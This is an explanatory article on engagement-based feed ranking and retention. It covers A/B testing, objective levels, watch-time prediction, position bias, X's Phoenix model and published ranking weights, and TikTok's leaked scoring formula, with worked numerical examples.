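# Engagement-based ranking on social platforms and its effect on retention

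## What engagement, ranking and retention mean

Engagement-based ranking is the practice of ordering a feed mainly by how likely each viewer is to act on each item, such as by watching, clicking, liking, replying or sharing. Facebook, Instagram, X (formerly Twitter), TikTok and YouTube all order their main feeds in roughly this way, and Netflix uses related methods to choose which films to show a member. The older alternative is the chronological feed, which puts the newest post first, often after some filtering. The order matters because few people reach the bottom of their feed. When Instagram announced its own switch to ranking in *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016), it reported that people were missing 70 percent of their feeds on average.

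Engagement is a user's action on one item. Tapping the heart under a friend's photo is engagement, and so is spending eleven seconds looking at it (dwell time, or watch time if the item is a video). A session is one continuous visit. A woman who opens Instagram on the bus, scrolls for ten minutes and puts her phone away has had one session, whatever she did in it. Retention is whether she comes back. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, define it as a user-level measure of "the active choice to use the platform" and give monthly active users, daily active users and sessions as examples. If the woman opens the app again on Tuesday, she counts as one of Tuesday's daily active users, even if she likes nothing.

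Engagement and the number of active days can differ widely. Someone who watches videos for three hours on Sunday and stays away until the next weekend produces a lot of engagement but only one active day, while someone who opens the app for four minutes every morning produces little engagement but seven active days. The phrase "active choice" also slightly overstates how deliberate these visits are, since a person who opens the app out of habit or in response to a notification counts the same as one who was looking forward to it.

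### One feed request

Facebook (2021) used an imaginary user called Juan to explain what happens when someone opens the app. The first stage, candidate retrieval, collects what Juan's friends, groups and pages have posted since his last login, along with older posts he has not yet seen and posts he has seen that have since started an interesting conversation among his friends. The total averages more than 1,000 posts per user per day. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Larger neural networks then predict how likely Juan is to like each post, comment on it, share it and so on. A formula called the value function multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results to give the post a single score. A last pass adjusts the order, for instance so that Juan does not get several videos in a row.

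### How platforms test a change

Much of what companies know about the effect of ranking comes from A/B tests, in which a platform changes the product for a randomly chosen group of users and compares them with the rest. Because only chance decides who gets the change, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change. Suppose that 50.0 percent of the comparison group opens the app on a given day, against 50.2 percent of the group with a new ranking formula. The new formula has brought back two more people in every thousand. With a single day's data, it takes roughly half a million users in each group to distinguish a gap this small from chance, which is one reason small platforms know less about retention than large ones.

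The usual test runs for a week or two, but habits can take longer to change. Platforms therefore also keep holdbacks, which are randomly chosen groups of users who go without a feature for months or years after everyone else has it. Twitter kept some of its users on a chronological feed from 2016 onward. For two years, Facebook ranked one group's feeds without some of its quality scores, which are ratings of a post, for example as clickbait or spam, that are the same for every viewer.

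Both designs measure how viewers respond to a different feed, but not how the people who write the posts, or the viewers' friends, would behave if everybody's feed changed at once. Cunningham and colleagues note this limitation for the chronological holdbacks.

### Four things a platform can maximize

"Engagement" has several meanings, so critics and company staff can both be right when critics say that platforms maximize it and staff reply that they don't. The most useful account of these meanings came out of an eight-hour workshop where platform staff and academics discussed what the industry knows about ranking. The 18 participants came from seven large content-ranking platforms, three universities and one institute, and included former employees of an eighth platform. They discussed and revised 20 propositions that the organizers had drafted from public information and personal experience,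 and looked for consensus on them.

The discussion was off the record. Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the paper, told Hendrix (2024) in the interview *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* that the group published the propositions it agreed on, each with the best public evidence it could find. That evidence includes company posts, academic papers, news reports and many of the internal documents that Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook in 2021. Stray described the result as conventional wisdom that nobody had publicly documented to this level before.

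People who had run the experiments took part, which is rare in this literature. But where a proposition rests on what "multiple platforms reported", readers cannot check which platforms those were or how large an effect they saw. The authors acknowledge that they know of no clear public evidence for one proposition, that ranking by users' answers to surveys about single posts helps retention.

Their paper separates four levels of objective, from the goals of a whole company down to the terms in a formula.

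| Level | What it is | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | A total that a team or the whole company works toward | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdback goal | A team's target over 6 to 12 months, measured against a group without the new features | Difference in daily active users, in items shown, in quality |
| Launch test | The experiment, usually 1 to 2 weeks long, that informs the decision to release a change | Difference in clicks, in items shown, in quality |
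| Value function | The formula that ranks items for one viewer | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

An invented platform shows how the top and bottom rows can differ. Its directors judge themselves by daily active users. Its value function has two terms:

score = P(click) + 10 × P(reply)

If a click has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10, a news photo with a 20 percent chance of a click and a 1 percent chance of a reply scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A question from a friend, with chances of 10 percent and 3 percent, scores 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 and ranks first. Cutting the weight on replies to 4 would give the photo 0.24 and the question 0.22, so the photo would rank first instead. To decide whether to make the change, the ranking team tests each version on a random group of users and keeps the one that brings more people back. The team measures this by daily active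 users, which are not part of the ranking formula.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for non-specialists, gives the standard explanation for why ranking formulas use engagement instead of daily users. A company may want advertising revenue, or happy users who return, but it has no good way to measure how showing one post at one moment contributes to either. It can measure engagement with every post within seconds, because the viewer either clicks or doesn't. Engagement therefore stands in for the slower goal, and according to the essay, developers know it is only a stand-in.

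In practice the levels do not always line up as neatly as on the invented platform. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, while company leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally give up a good deal of engagement for a small gain in retention. If that is right, a team can meet its target with a change that its leaders would have refused. Ravi Iyer, who also co-wrote the workshop paper and spent about four and a half years at Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), told Hendrix how hard it is to persuade colleagues that something bad for their current numbers will turn out well in two years.

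### Why retention is worth money

A platform that sells advertising earns roughly the number of visitors multiplied by the minutes each one stays, the adverts each one sees per minute, and the price of an advert. Ranking can affect the first two. Accounts of YouTube tend to stress how long people stay. ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, attributes the site's recommendations to the company's wish to keep users watching, and so seeing adverts, for as long as possible. The number of users also mattered when Twitter changed its timeline in 2016. The Christian Science Monitor's *To keep the network growing, Twitter revamps people's timelines* (2016) presented the change as an attempt to attract more users and advertisers and improve the company's finances.

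If a user spends ten extra minutes in the app today, the company earns the advertising revenue from those minutes once, whereas a user who keeps the habit of opening the app also brings in revenue on later days. The company therefore has a financial reason to give up some engagement now for a little more retention.

Netflix earns most of its revenue from monthly fees, so an extra hour of viewing by a member on a plan without adverts earns it nothing directly. Its revenue from that member depends on when they cancel. If the same share *c* of members cancels every month, the average membership lasts 1/*c* months, which is 50 months at a cancellation rate of 2 percent and 40 months at 2.5 percent. With a monthly fee of $15 (all these figures are illustrative), the higher rate reduces revenue by $150 per member. Retention also means something slightly different at Netflix than at Facebook, because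 a member who watches nothing all month but keeps paying still counts as retained in the company's accounts.

### From time order to prediction

Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006, and at first its staff ranked it by hand. In MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead* (August 2013), product chief Chris Cox describes the early work as "turning knobs", which meant ranking photos a little higher and stories from outside apps a little lower, often in response to angry emails. The World Economic Forum's *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old* (2016) dates the first algorithm for ordering updates to 2009.

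That system became known as EdgeRank. It used three numbers: affinity (how close the viewer was to the source), weight (what kind of action someone had taken on the content) and decay (how old it was). Its simplified public form multiplied the three for each interaction with a story and added up the products. This rewarded past engagement rather than predicting what a given viewer would do next. Facebook began to replace EdgeRank with machine learning around the start of 2011. By 2013 Lars Backstrom, who managed the ranking engineers, was describing to MarTech a modern calculation that estimated how likely a given user was to like each story and how likely they were to hide it.

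YouTube ranked by expected clicks before it switched to watch time in 2012. Twitter and Instagram showed posts in time order until 2016. Twitter made a cautious change first, in February. *Never miss important Tweets from people you follow* announced an optional setting that put the tweets a user was most likely to care about at the top, newest first, and left the rest of the timeline unchanged below them. Twitter planned to turn the setting on for everyone some weeks later, though users could turn it off. Even so, Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Twitter’s New Algorithmic Filtering Is Here and Optional*, reported a week of anxiety among the site's most passionate users before the launch. Instagram announced its change in March, and every user had the new feed by June (Nieman Lab, 2016).

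Both companies justified the switch by citing higher engagement. Instagram reported that people in its trial liked and commented more, and Twitter reported that people who used the new feature tweeted and retweeted more. The Twitter comparison is weak because people who switch on an optional feature may well have been more active already. Neither company gave a figure for return visits in its announcement. Evidence on return visits came later, from the experiments that put some users back on a chronological feed.

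Reddit, where users vote posts up and down, followed in 2021, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Its "Best" order had combined votes, the age of a post and the time a user spent in each community. Social Media Today reported at the release that the new version used machine learning to predict which posts a person would enjoy, based on their own activity. Reddit did not change its other sorting options.

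TikTok never had a time-ordered main feed. Its For You page picks videos by predicted engagement and depends very little on whom the viewer follows, and its success has led older platforms to move in the same direction. In 2016 Instagram promised that "all the posts will still be there, just in a different order." Ten years later, its feed also includes posts from accounts the viewer has never followed, drawn from public content across the site. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a description updated in June 2026, lists some of the predictions used to choose posts, including how likely viewers are to scroll to the next post and how long they will spend on short videos after tapping one.

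## How a platform predicts what a viewer will do

Every prediction on Meta's list comes from a model trained on records of earlier viewing. Whenever a platform shows someone an item (the industry calls this an impression), its servers log what the person did next, such as tapping the heart, reading for eleven seconds, writing a reply or scrolling past. These records give the model the right answers to learn from, so nobody has to label the data by hand. YouTube's 2016 models had about one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned from hundreds of billions of examples, according to a blog note by Downes, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*. Some kinds of record are much more plentiful than others. In the data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou that Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) used in *Leveraging Watch-time Feedback for Short-Video Recommendations*,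 the average user watched 133.7 short videos a day. Each viewing adds a record of watching, while the same person may go a week without sharing anything.

The log also records the information the platform had when it showed the item, which engineers call features. For Juan, the imaginary user in Facebook's explanation, these might include his language, the accounts he follows, the age and author of the post, the hour, and how often he has commented on this cousin's photos before. Features have to date from before the outcome. If the record of a post Juan saw on Monday included the likes it had collected by Friday, the model would learn to rely on a number that isn't available when it ranks a new post.

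### Retrieval by similarity

Candidate retrieval has to be quick because the feed must appear moments after Juan opens the app. Google Cloud's *Implement two tower retrieval large scale candidate generation* describes a design for developers in which retrieval cuts millions of items to hundreds, and ranking then keeps a few dozen.

Retrieval commonly uses two neural networks, or towers. One turns the platform's data about the viewer into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each item. Training adjusts both networks so that a viewer's vector lies close to the vectors of items the viewer engaged with and far from others. The system measures closeness with the dot product, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If Juan's vector is (0.8, 0.6), a bread-baking video at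 (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a match report at (−0.6, 0.8) scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Training places two baking videos near each other because many of the same people watched both, without anyone deciding what the numbers mean.

The method is fast because an item's vector is the same for every viewer. The platform can compute millions of item vectors in advance, compute one vector for Juan when he opens the app, and search for the item vectors nearest to his. But the outputs of the two networks are combined only in that final multiplication, so retrieval can miss anything that depends on a particular pairing of viewer and item, such as Juan's long-running argument with one author. The ranking model processes viewer and item together, so it can detect these effects, but only for items that retrieval has selected.

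### Training and calibration

For each action, the ranking model outputs a probability *p*. Training compares it with what happened and charges a penalty, known as the log loss or cross-entropy:

loss = −ln(p) if the viewer acted, −ln(1 − p) if not

When a model predicts a 20 percent chance of a click, its loss is 1.61 if the viewer clicks and 0.22 if he doesn't. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss over all the examples. If 1,000 impressions have the same inputs and 20 of them led to a click, the model predicts the same click probability, p, for each. Their total loss is −20 ln(p) − 980 ln(1 − p), which is smallest where 20/p = 980/(1 − p). This gives p = 0.02, the actual click rate.

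Engineers call a model calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 3 percent of the posts with a predicted 3 percent chance of a reply do get one. Calibration matters when a formula adds several predictions together. It would hardly matter for a feed that ranked by a single prediction, since doubling every number leaves the order unchanged. On the invented platform of the previous section, cutting the weight on replies from 10 to 4 moved a news photo above a friend's question. A model whose reply probabilities were all 40 percent of the true values would have the same effect, even with the weight still at 10.

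The loss pushes a model toward calibration, but its predictions can become miscalibrated when users' habits change after training or when engineers alter the mix of training examples. Most impressions end without a click, so a team may save computing time by keeping every click but only one in ten non-clicks. If 1,000 impressions produce 20 clicks, the model trains on 20 clicks and 98 non-clicks and learns a click rate of 17 percent instead of 2 percent. Dividing the learned odds (the ratio of clicks to non-clicks) by ten corrects this, turning 20/98 into the true odds of 20/980.

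### YouTube's watch-time odds

YouTube weighted some of its training examples so that the odds its model learned would estimate seconds watched. Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin published the method in 2016, four years after the site had moved from clicks to watch time. They chose to predict expected watch time per impression because ranking by click rate promotes clickbait, meaning videos with a deceptive title or picture that viewers start and then abandon (hardikp, 2017, *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)*).

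Let N be the number of impressions, k the number that led to a click, and Tᵢ the seconds watched after click i. YouTube gave each clicked impression a weight of Tᵢ and each unclicked one a weight of 1. For a group of impressions that look alike to the model, the total loss becomes

loss = −(ΣTᵢ) ln(p) − (N − k) ln(1 − p)

and it is smallest when

odds = p / (1 − p) = ΣTᵢ / (N − k)

Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), who review the method in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, divide the top and bottom by N, which gives

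odds = (mean watch time per impression) / (1 − click rate)

Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and 20 people click, each watching for 300 seconds. Dividing the 6,000 seconds watched by the 980 impressions without a click gives odds of 6.12. The true mean watch time per impression is 6,000/1,000, or 6.0 seconds, so the estimate is 2 percent too high because its denominator leaves out the 20 clicks. The model's *p* is now 86 percent and no longer the chance of a click, but this doesn't matter because the system never uses it that way. In a logistic model the odds are e^s, where s is the network's raw output, so when ranking videos YouTube computes e^s and treats the result as the expected watch time in seconds.

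The approximation holds only when clicks are rare. Zhan and colleagues put YouTube's click rate at around 1 percent, where the error is negligible. At higher rates, the method again begins to favor videos that get more clicks. If 200 of 1,000 viewers click and watch for 30 seconds each, the mean watch time is still 6.0 seconds, but the odds are 6,000/800, or 7.5, so this video would rank above the first one.

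The approximation fails on TikTok. A YouTube viewer sees several videos and clicks on one, whereas TikTok shows one video at a time (Quan, 2023). When every video starts automatically, there are no unclicked impressions, so N − k is zero and the odds are undefined. *Tree based Progressive Regression Model for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-video Recommendation* (2023) notes that engineers cannot apply the YouTube method directly to full-screen feeds, and that the method's weighting can cause severe bias.

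### Many predictions from one network

Watch time alone also misses a good deal, such as whether a viewer resented the video they sat through. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube ranking system with several goals. The system estimates several behaviors, because no single one, whether clicking, rating or commenting, "independently reflect[s] true user utility" (quoted in Wikibase Personal data, *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*).

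YouTube predicts different behaviors with a multi-gate mixture of experts, a compromise between a separate network for each behavior and a single shared network. Separate networks would take more computation and waste data, since what the system learns from billions of clicks helps it predict rare comments. With a single network, training it to predict one behavior can worsen its predictions of another, because features that predict clicks well, such as a startling thumbnail, may predict ratings badly. In YouTube's system, several sub-networks, called experts, receive the same inputs, and a small gate for each behavior sets how much of each expert's output to use. The gate for clicks might use mostly the first and second experts and the gate for ratings mostly the second and fifth, so the two predictions would share the second expert but otherwise rely mostly on different ones.

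Training adds up the losses for all the behaviors. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for YouTube Shorts, the site's feed of short videos, that multiplies each loss by 1 if the platform observed that kind of feedback and by 0 if it did not. Without this step, a viewer who never received a satisfaction survey would count as a viewer who gave a bad answer.

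### What the log leaves out

The log records viewers' responses only to items that an earlier version of the ranking showed, in the positions where it placed them. A post at the top of the feed gets more clicks than it would lower down because more people see it. In a hypothetical feed, 90 percent of viewers see the first slot and 30 percent reach the tenth. Post A is first and 9 percent of all viewers click on it, while post B is tenth and 6 percent do. Among those who saw each post, the click rates were 10 percent for A and 20 percent for B. A model trained on the raw rates will keep A on top, and the clicks A gets there will reinforce the mistake in the next round of training. Karra Taniskidou, Zhao and Murray, in *Nudging neural click prediction models to pay attention to position*, describe this effect as self-reinforcing and harmful to recommendations in both the short and the long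 run.

One way to correct for position bias is to give position its own small network. During training, the main network estimates how relevant an item is, the small one estimates how much the item's slot contributed to the click, and the sum of their outputs predicts the click. When the platform ranks new items, it leaves out the slot's contribution. The newsletter Machine Learning Frontiers traces the first formal account of this method to 2019 work on Huawei's app store, and Kumthekar and colleagues used a similar split at YouTube the same year.

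If the old ranking was any good, the best items tend to be at the top already. A high click rate in the first slot then reflects both the slot and the item, and it is often impossible to separate the two effects from the data alone. Karra Taniskidou and colleagues showed with synthetic data how hard it is to control for this. Their method trains the network to explain as much as it can by position before using other features, and it corrected for position-like features on two real datasets. It seems likely to sometimes give a good post too little credit.

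None of this helps with a video that Juan never saw. If the system has shown him only football, it has no record of how he responds to woodworking and must predict his response from those of similar viewers. The only direct remedy is to show some items without strong evidence that they will do well. X's code does this for small accounts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial, AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026. The system can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around the fifteenth slot, and it then logs viewers' reactions to that post.

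### Seconds favor long videos

Watch time is biased toward longer videos. Someone who loves a 15-second clip and watches it to the end adds 15 seconds of watch time, but if the same person gets bored and leaves a ten-minute video after 40 seconds, that adds 40. Dividing watch time by video length shifts the bias toward short videos, because viewers have less time to leave before the end. The clip then scores 100 percent and the long video about 7 percent, and even a fairly good ten-minute video will struggle to match the clip.

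The first of these, predicting more seconds of viewing for long videos, is correct as a forecast of watch time, so a company that only wanted watch time could leave it uncorrected. It becomes a bias when the company treats watch time as a sign that viewers liked the video.

Zhan and colleagues account for video length by sorting videos into groups of similar length and predicting how a viewing's watch time will rank within its group. Forty seconds might be a poor result among ten-minute videos, while 15 seconds is the best possible result for a 15-second clip. *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025) points out that the YouTube method instead assumes that interest rises linearly with watch time.

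An average watch time also hides how individual viewers watched. Two 60-second videos can both average 20 seconds, one because everyone leaves after 20 seconds and the other because a third of viewers stay to the end and the rest leave at once. *Beyond a Scalar* (Zhou, 2026) replaces the single estimate with a set of probabilities, including those of finishing the video and of watching for longer than its length. On three public datasets, two of them from Kuaishou, its typical error in seconds was 1.9 to 8.5 percent smaller than that of the best of nine earlier methods. These tests used stored data, so they cannot show how viewers would respond to the resulting feed.

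Chang and colleagues ran a live test of their model for YouTube Shorts, which has two parts. The first predicts as much of the viewer's behavior as it can from only the length of the video, the viewer's general habits and the circumstances of the session. The second uses all the inputs but is trained to explain only what the first could not. It divides that remainder into three components: how much the viewer consumes, how actively they respond, and whether the response is favorable. In the paper's example, three people have the same watch time because they all watch a long video to the end, but one then scrolls on, one taps like and one taps dislike.

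In a 14-day A/B test against YouTube's existing model, the new model raised the company's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67 percent. The paper, written entirely by Google employees, does not explain how the company measures enjoyment. On stored data, the new model was much better at predicting likes, scoring 0.319 against the old model's 0.252 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its score for predicting which videos people would finish was lower, at 0.672 against 0.690, and most of the loss came from videos shorter than a minute. The paper attributes this loss to an easy advantage the old model gained by using the fact that people finish short videos. That explanation is plausible, but the old model is still better for predicting completions.

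In the same paper's results for likes, the part that used only the video's length, the session and the viewer's habits scored 0.186 by itself, compared with 0.072 for the part meant to capture preference and 0.319 for the two together. Some people like nearly every video they see, so a model that learns from likes without allowing for this will partly learn who those people are.

### X's Phoenix model

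Much of the engineering described so far consists of people choosing what information a model should use. X has tried to remove that work. It published the code of its For You feed on January 20, 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*), and released further versions in May and August. X (2026) says the system is free of "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The model takes the viewer's recent actions in sequence, instead of counts such as "replies to this author last month", and learns which actions matter.

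The model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted it from the code of Grok-1, an earlier language model. A transformer processes a sequence of elements and uses a step called attention to let each one draw information from others. The elements are pieces of words in a language model, while Phoenix uses one element for the viewer, up to 128 for past actions and up to 32 for candidate posts, according to nisalrenuja's reading of the code. Each past action combines the post, its author, what the viewer did and where in the app the viewer did it.

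The system also needs a learned vector for each user, author and post, but a table with one row per post would keep growing as new posts arrive. *Phoenix*, the documentation that accompanies the code, describes using several hash functions, which are fixed rules that turn an identifier into a row number in a table of limited size. Two posts may share a row under one rule but seldom under all of them, so their combined vectors usually differ.

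Phoenix handles both retrieval and ranking. For retrieval, a transformer condenses the viewer's history into one vector, and a much smaller network produces vectors for posts from the whole site. A separate store, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the viewer follows. Posts from both sources then go to the ranking transformer. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale notes that Facebook, unlike Phoenix, uses a lightweight model between the two stages.

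During ranking, a mask controls which parts of the input can draw on which others. The viewer and his past actions can all draw on one another. Each candidate post can draw on the viewer, the history and itself, but not on other candidates. A post about a flood therefore gets the same score whether the other 31 candidates are jokes or more posts about the flood. X says this keeps scores consistent and allows them to be stored for reuse. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found this reuse in the August code, which keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, so a viewer who refreshes within that time may get a feed built from the same pool. However, the scores don't account for repetition among the candidates. If four candidates cover the same story, all four may score highly, and later steps have to spread them out.

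Phoenix outputs a list of predictions for each candidate. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, counted 18 probabilities and one estimate of viewing time in the January code. The probabilities included those of a like, a reply, a repost, a share by direct message, a block and a report. By August, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counted about sixty predictions. The value function separately sets how much weight each prediction gets.

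The released documents leave unclear whether the model uses a fresh post's current engagement. According to codepointer, the model receives that engagement with each request, so the post's score can change as likes come in. But the diagram of inputs in *Phoenix* shows only the post, its author and the part of the app for each candidate, with no running count of likes.

### Gains from larger models

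Companies favor this design partly because they hope it will improve with size, as language models have. The most ambitious published test is Meta's. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai et al., 2024) treated recommendation as predicting the next event in a long sequence of a user's actions, and called the resulting models generative recommenders. The largest had 1.5 trillion parameters and raised engagement by 12.4 percent in online A/B tests. The paper also reported that quality followed a power law in training computation over a thousandfold range, so each tenfold increase in computation brought a similar proportional gain.

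Kuaishou's OneRec model, which Deng and colleagues described in 2025, replaces the separate retrieval and ranking stages with one network that generates a list of videos directly. Accuracy improved as the team enlarged the model from 50 million to one billion parameters. In a live test on Kuaishou's main feed, OneRec increased watch time by 1.6 percent.

The live figures from both companies compare a new design with an old one, so they don't separate the effect of size from the effects of other changes. The experiments that varied size are better evidence of its effect, but they measured prediction accuracy. Neither the live figures nor the experiments show whether more people came back.

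X has published no comparable measurements. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that new users are spending more time on the site, Social Media Today reported, but that figure had no comparison group. Musk said of the published code, "Yes, the algorithm sucks". The model in the May release has two layers and vectors of 256 numbers. Machine Learning At Scale calls it a toy and guesses that the real one is at least ten times larger in every dimension.

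### X's October 2026 change

Musk announced the next change to X's algorithm in October 2026. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presented it as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), Musk posted that X's models will predict more accurately how long a user will view a post, and will identify posts that people read from beginning to end. The changes apply to both retrieval and ranking. X has not said when users will get them or how much weight the new predictions will have relative to the existing ones.

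The first part is a smaller change than the headlines suggest, since the January code already predicted viewing time and whether someone would watch a video through. It had no equivalent prediction for written posts, so predicting whether someone will finish reading would be new. Length distorts both measures for text, as it does for video. A reader may finish a one-line joke in two seconds and give up on an essay after forty. Ranking by seconds alone would favor the essay, while ranking by completion alone would favor the joke, even over an essay that someone read for five minutes and left just before the end. With both predictions, X could compare each post with others of the same length, as Zhan and colleagues did for video, but it has not announced that it will.

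## How predictions are weighted into one score

The reading predictions that X announced in October will change its feed only as far as their weights allow. X's value function, like those of other large platforms, has this form:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ) + Σ vⱼ × E(amountⱼ)

P is the predicted probability that a viewer takes an action, such as replying. E is the expected value of a measured quantity, mainly seconds of viewing. The weights w and v are fixed numbers. They are negative for actions that suggest dislike, so a post that Juan may well report loses points.

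Training produces the probabilities, but people have to choose the weights because the log doesn't record how many likes a reply is worth to the company. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling every weight leaves the order of the feed unchanged.

### X's published weights

X gave this formula in its May 2026 release but left out the weights, which it published on August 13 in a configuration file. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, describes this file as the one in live use. The marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026) lists the same values in *X published the real rules of reach*. Twitter had published an earlier set of weights in 2023. In the table, a dash means that the set had no closely comparable weight.

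| Predicted action | Twitter, April 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Quote the post | – | 5 |
| Send by direct message | – | 5 |
| Copy the link | – | 20 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Open the post | – | 0.4 |
| Visit the author's profile | 12 (if the viewer also likes or replies there) | 0 |
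| Each second of viewing | – | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (one weight with block and mute) | −43.2 |
| Block the author | see above | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | see above | −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

X has kept changing the weights. It set the weight for "not interested" to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 by early December. By then it had also raised the weight for a like to 0.708 and lowered the weight for opening a post to 0.274, while leaving those for muting, blocking and reporting at their August values.

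The code now also has labels for posts that bait people into replying, sharing or clicking. According to X, predicted replies add nothing to the score of a post labeled as reply bait. The public code lacks the final switch that would turn this rule on, so it may not be in effect yet.

### Two posts compared

Suppose Phoenix, X's ranking model, makes these predictions for one viewer. Post A has a 10 percent chance of a like, a 1 percent chance of a reply and a 0.01 percent chance of a report. Post B has chances of 4 percent, 3 percent and 0.02 percent. With the August weights, and leaving out every other term, the scores are

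A = 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0001 = 0.0766

B = 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 − 234 × 0.0002 = 0.1232

Post B ranks higher even though the viewer is less than half as likely to like it and twice as likely to report it. Its reply probability is two percentage points higher, which adds 0.10 to its score and outweighs both disadvantages. If B's report probability rose from 0.0002 to 0.0004 (from one viewer in 5,000 to one in 2,500), its score would fall to 0.0764 and A would rank higher. The order of these two posts therefore depends on how accurately the model predicts reports, which are very rare.

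Viewing time could also reverse the order. If the model expects this viewer to spend 20 seconds on A and five on B, A gains 0.08 and B gains 0.02, which puts A ahead by 0.1566 to 0.1432. The weight of 0.004 is small beside the others but applies to every second, so ten expected seconds add as much as eight percentage points of like probability. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that this is arithmetic on the coefficients, and that each term's contribution in practice depends on how the model normalizes its outputs.

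### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

The formula uses the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. Soon after the August release, people were repeating that one report cancels 468 likes. They had divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5). X added a comment to the code on August 14 to correct them.

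The ratio means that if the predicted probability of a report rises by 0.0001, the predicted probability of a like has to rise by 0.0468 to keep the score the same. But a rise of 0.0001 is large for reports. According to the comment, as Antipov relates it, the average predicted probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like. If a typical post has a like probability of p, likes add 0.5p to its score and reports subtract less than 0.234p. So on an average post the report term removes less than half of what the like term adds, and it decides the outcome only when the predicted risk of a report is unusually high.

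When someone reports a post, the report becomes a training example. It counts for ranking only if that person saw the post in the home feed, and it mostly affects what X recommends to people who behave similarly. A group that shares a link to a post in a chat and reports it together should therefore have little effect on the post's ranking. The reports could still trigger moderation, which is separate from this formula.

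A comment in X's code says the weights reflect both how much the company values an action and how often the action happens. The large weight on copying a link, 40 times that of a like, therefore also doesn't establish the company's priorities by itself. Social Media Today repeated a Business Insider reporter's reading that it shows the system focuses mainly on driving shares. Suppose viewers like 2 percent of posts and copy the link to 0.05 percent (invented rates). Each term then adds 0.01 to the average score, so the factor of 40 only makes up for how rarely viewers copy links.

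A term's influence on the ranking depends on how much it varies from post to post, not on its average contribution, because adding the same amount to every post leaves the order unchanged. If like probabilities run from 1 to 30 percent, the like term can separate two posts by up to 0.145. If the chance of a copied link runs from zero to 0.2 percent, that term can separate them by at most 0.04, despite its larger weight. X has published the weights but not the spread of the predictions, so nobody outside the company can rank the terms by influence.

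### Twitter's weights in 2023

The left-hand column of the table comes from the code Twitter released in spring 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists most of the values, and ernests' *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* adds the weight of 75 for a reply that the tweet's author engages with. Twitter revised the file within days of releasing it. Messing, a political scientist who had worked at Twitter, saw no sign that the code was fake but called the release highly redacted and incomplete (*What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*).

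A reply had 27 times the weight of a like in 2023, compared with ten times in August 2026. With the 2023 weights, post A would score 0.1481 and post B 0.3512, so B would have more than twice A's score instead of 1.6 times. B would also keep its lead until its report probability reached 0.00075. The comparison is rough because a different model made the predictions in 2023, and its reply probabilities may have been higher or lower than Phoenix's.

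Twitter's documentation for the 2023 model is a rare account of how such weights are chosen. Engineers first set them so that each term contributed about equally to the average score, which by itself gives rare actions large weights. They then adjusted the weights from time to time to improve the platform's metrics.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* welcomed the heavy weight on predicted negative feedback because it lets users improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. It also warned that platforms change their weights often, so any published list soon goes out of date. *Twitter Thoughts For You* (thezvi, 2026) pointed out that when X released new code in January 2026, some users presented the 2023 values as those of the new system, including the weight of 75 for an author's response.

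### The formula in TikTok's leaked document

TikTok's version became public in December 2021, when Ben Smith of The New York Times described an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101". Engineers in Beijing had written it to explain the recommendation system to colleagues without a technical background. It gives this formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

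V is the value, or weight, that TikTok attaches to each outcome. According to the document, the real formula is much more complicated than this one but follows the same logic. The document lists retention and time spent as the measures TikTok wanted to improve.

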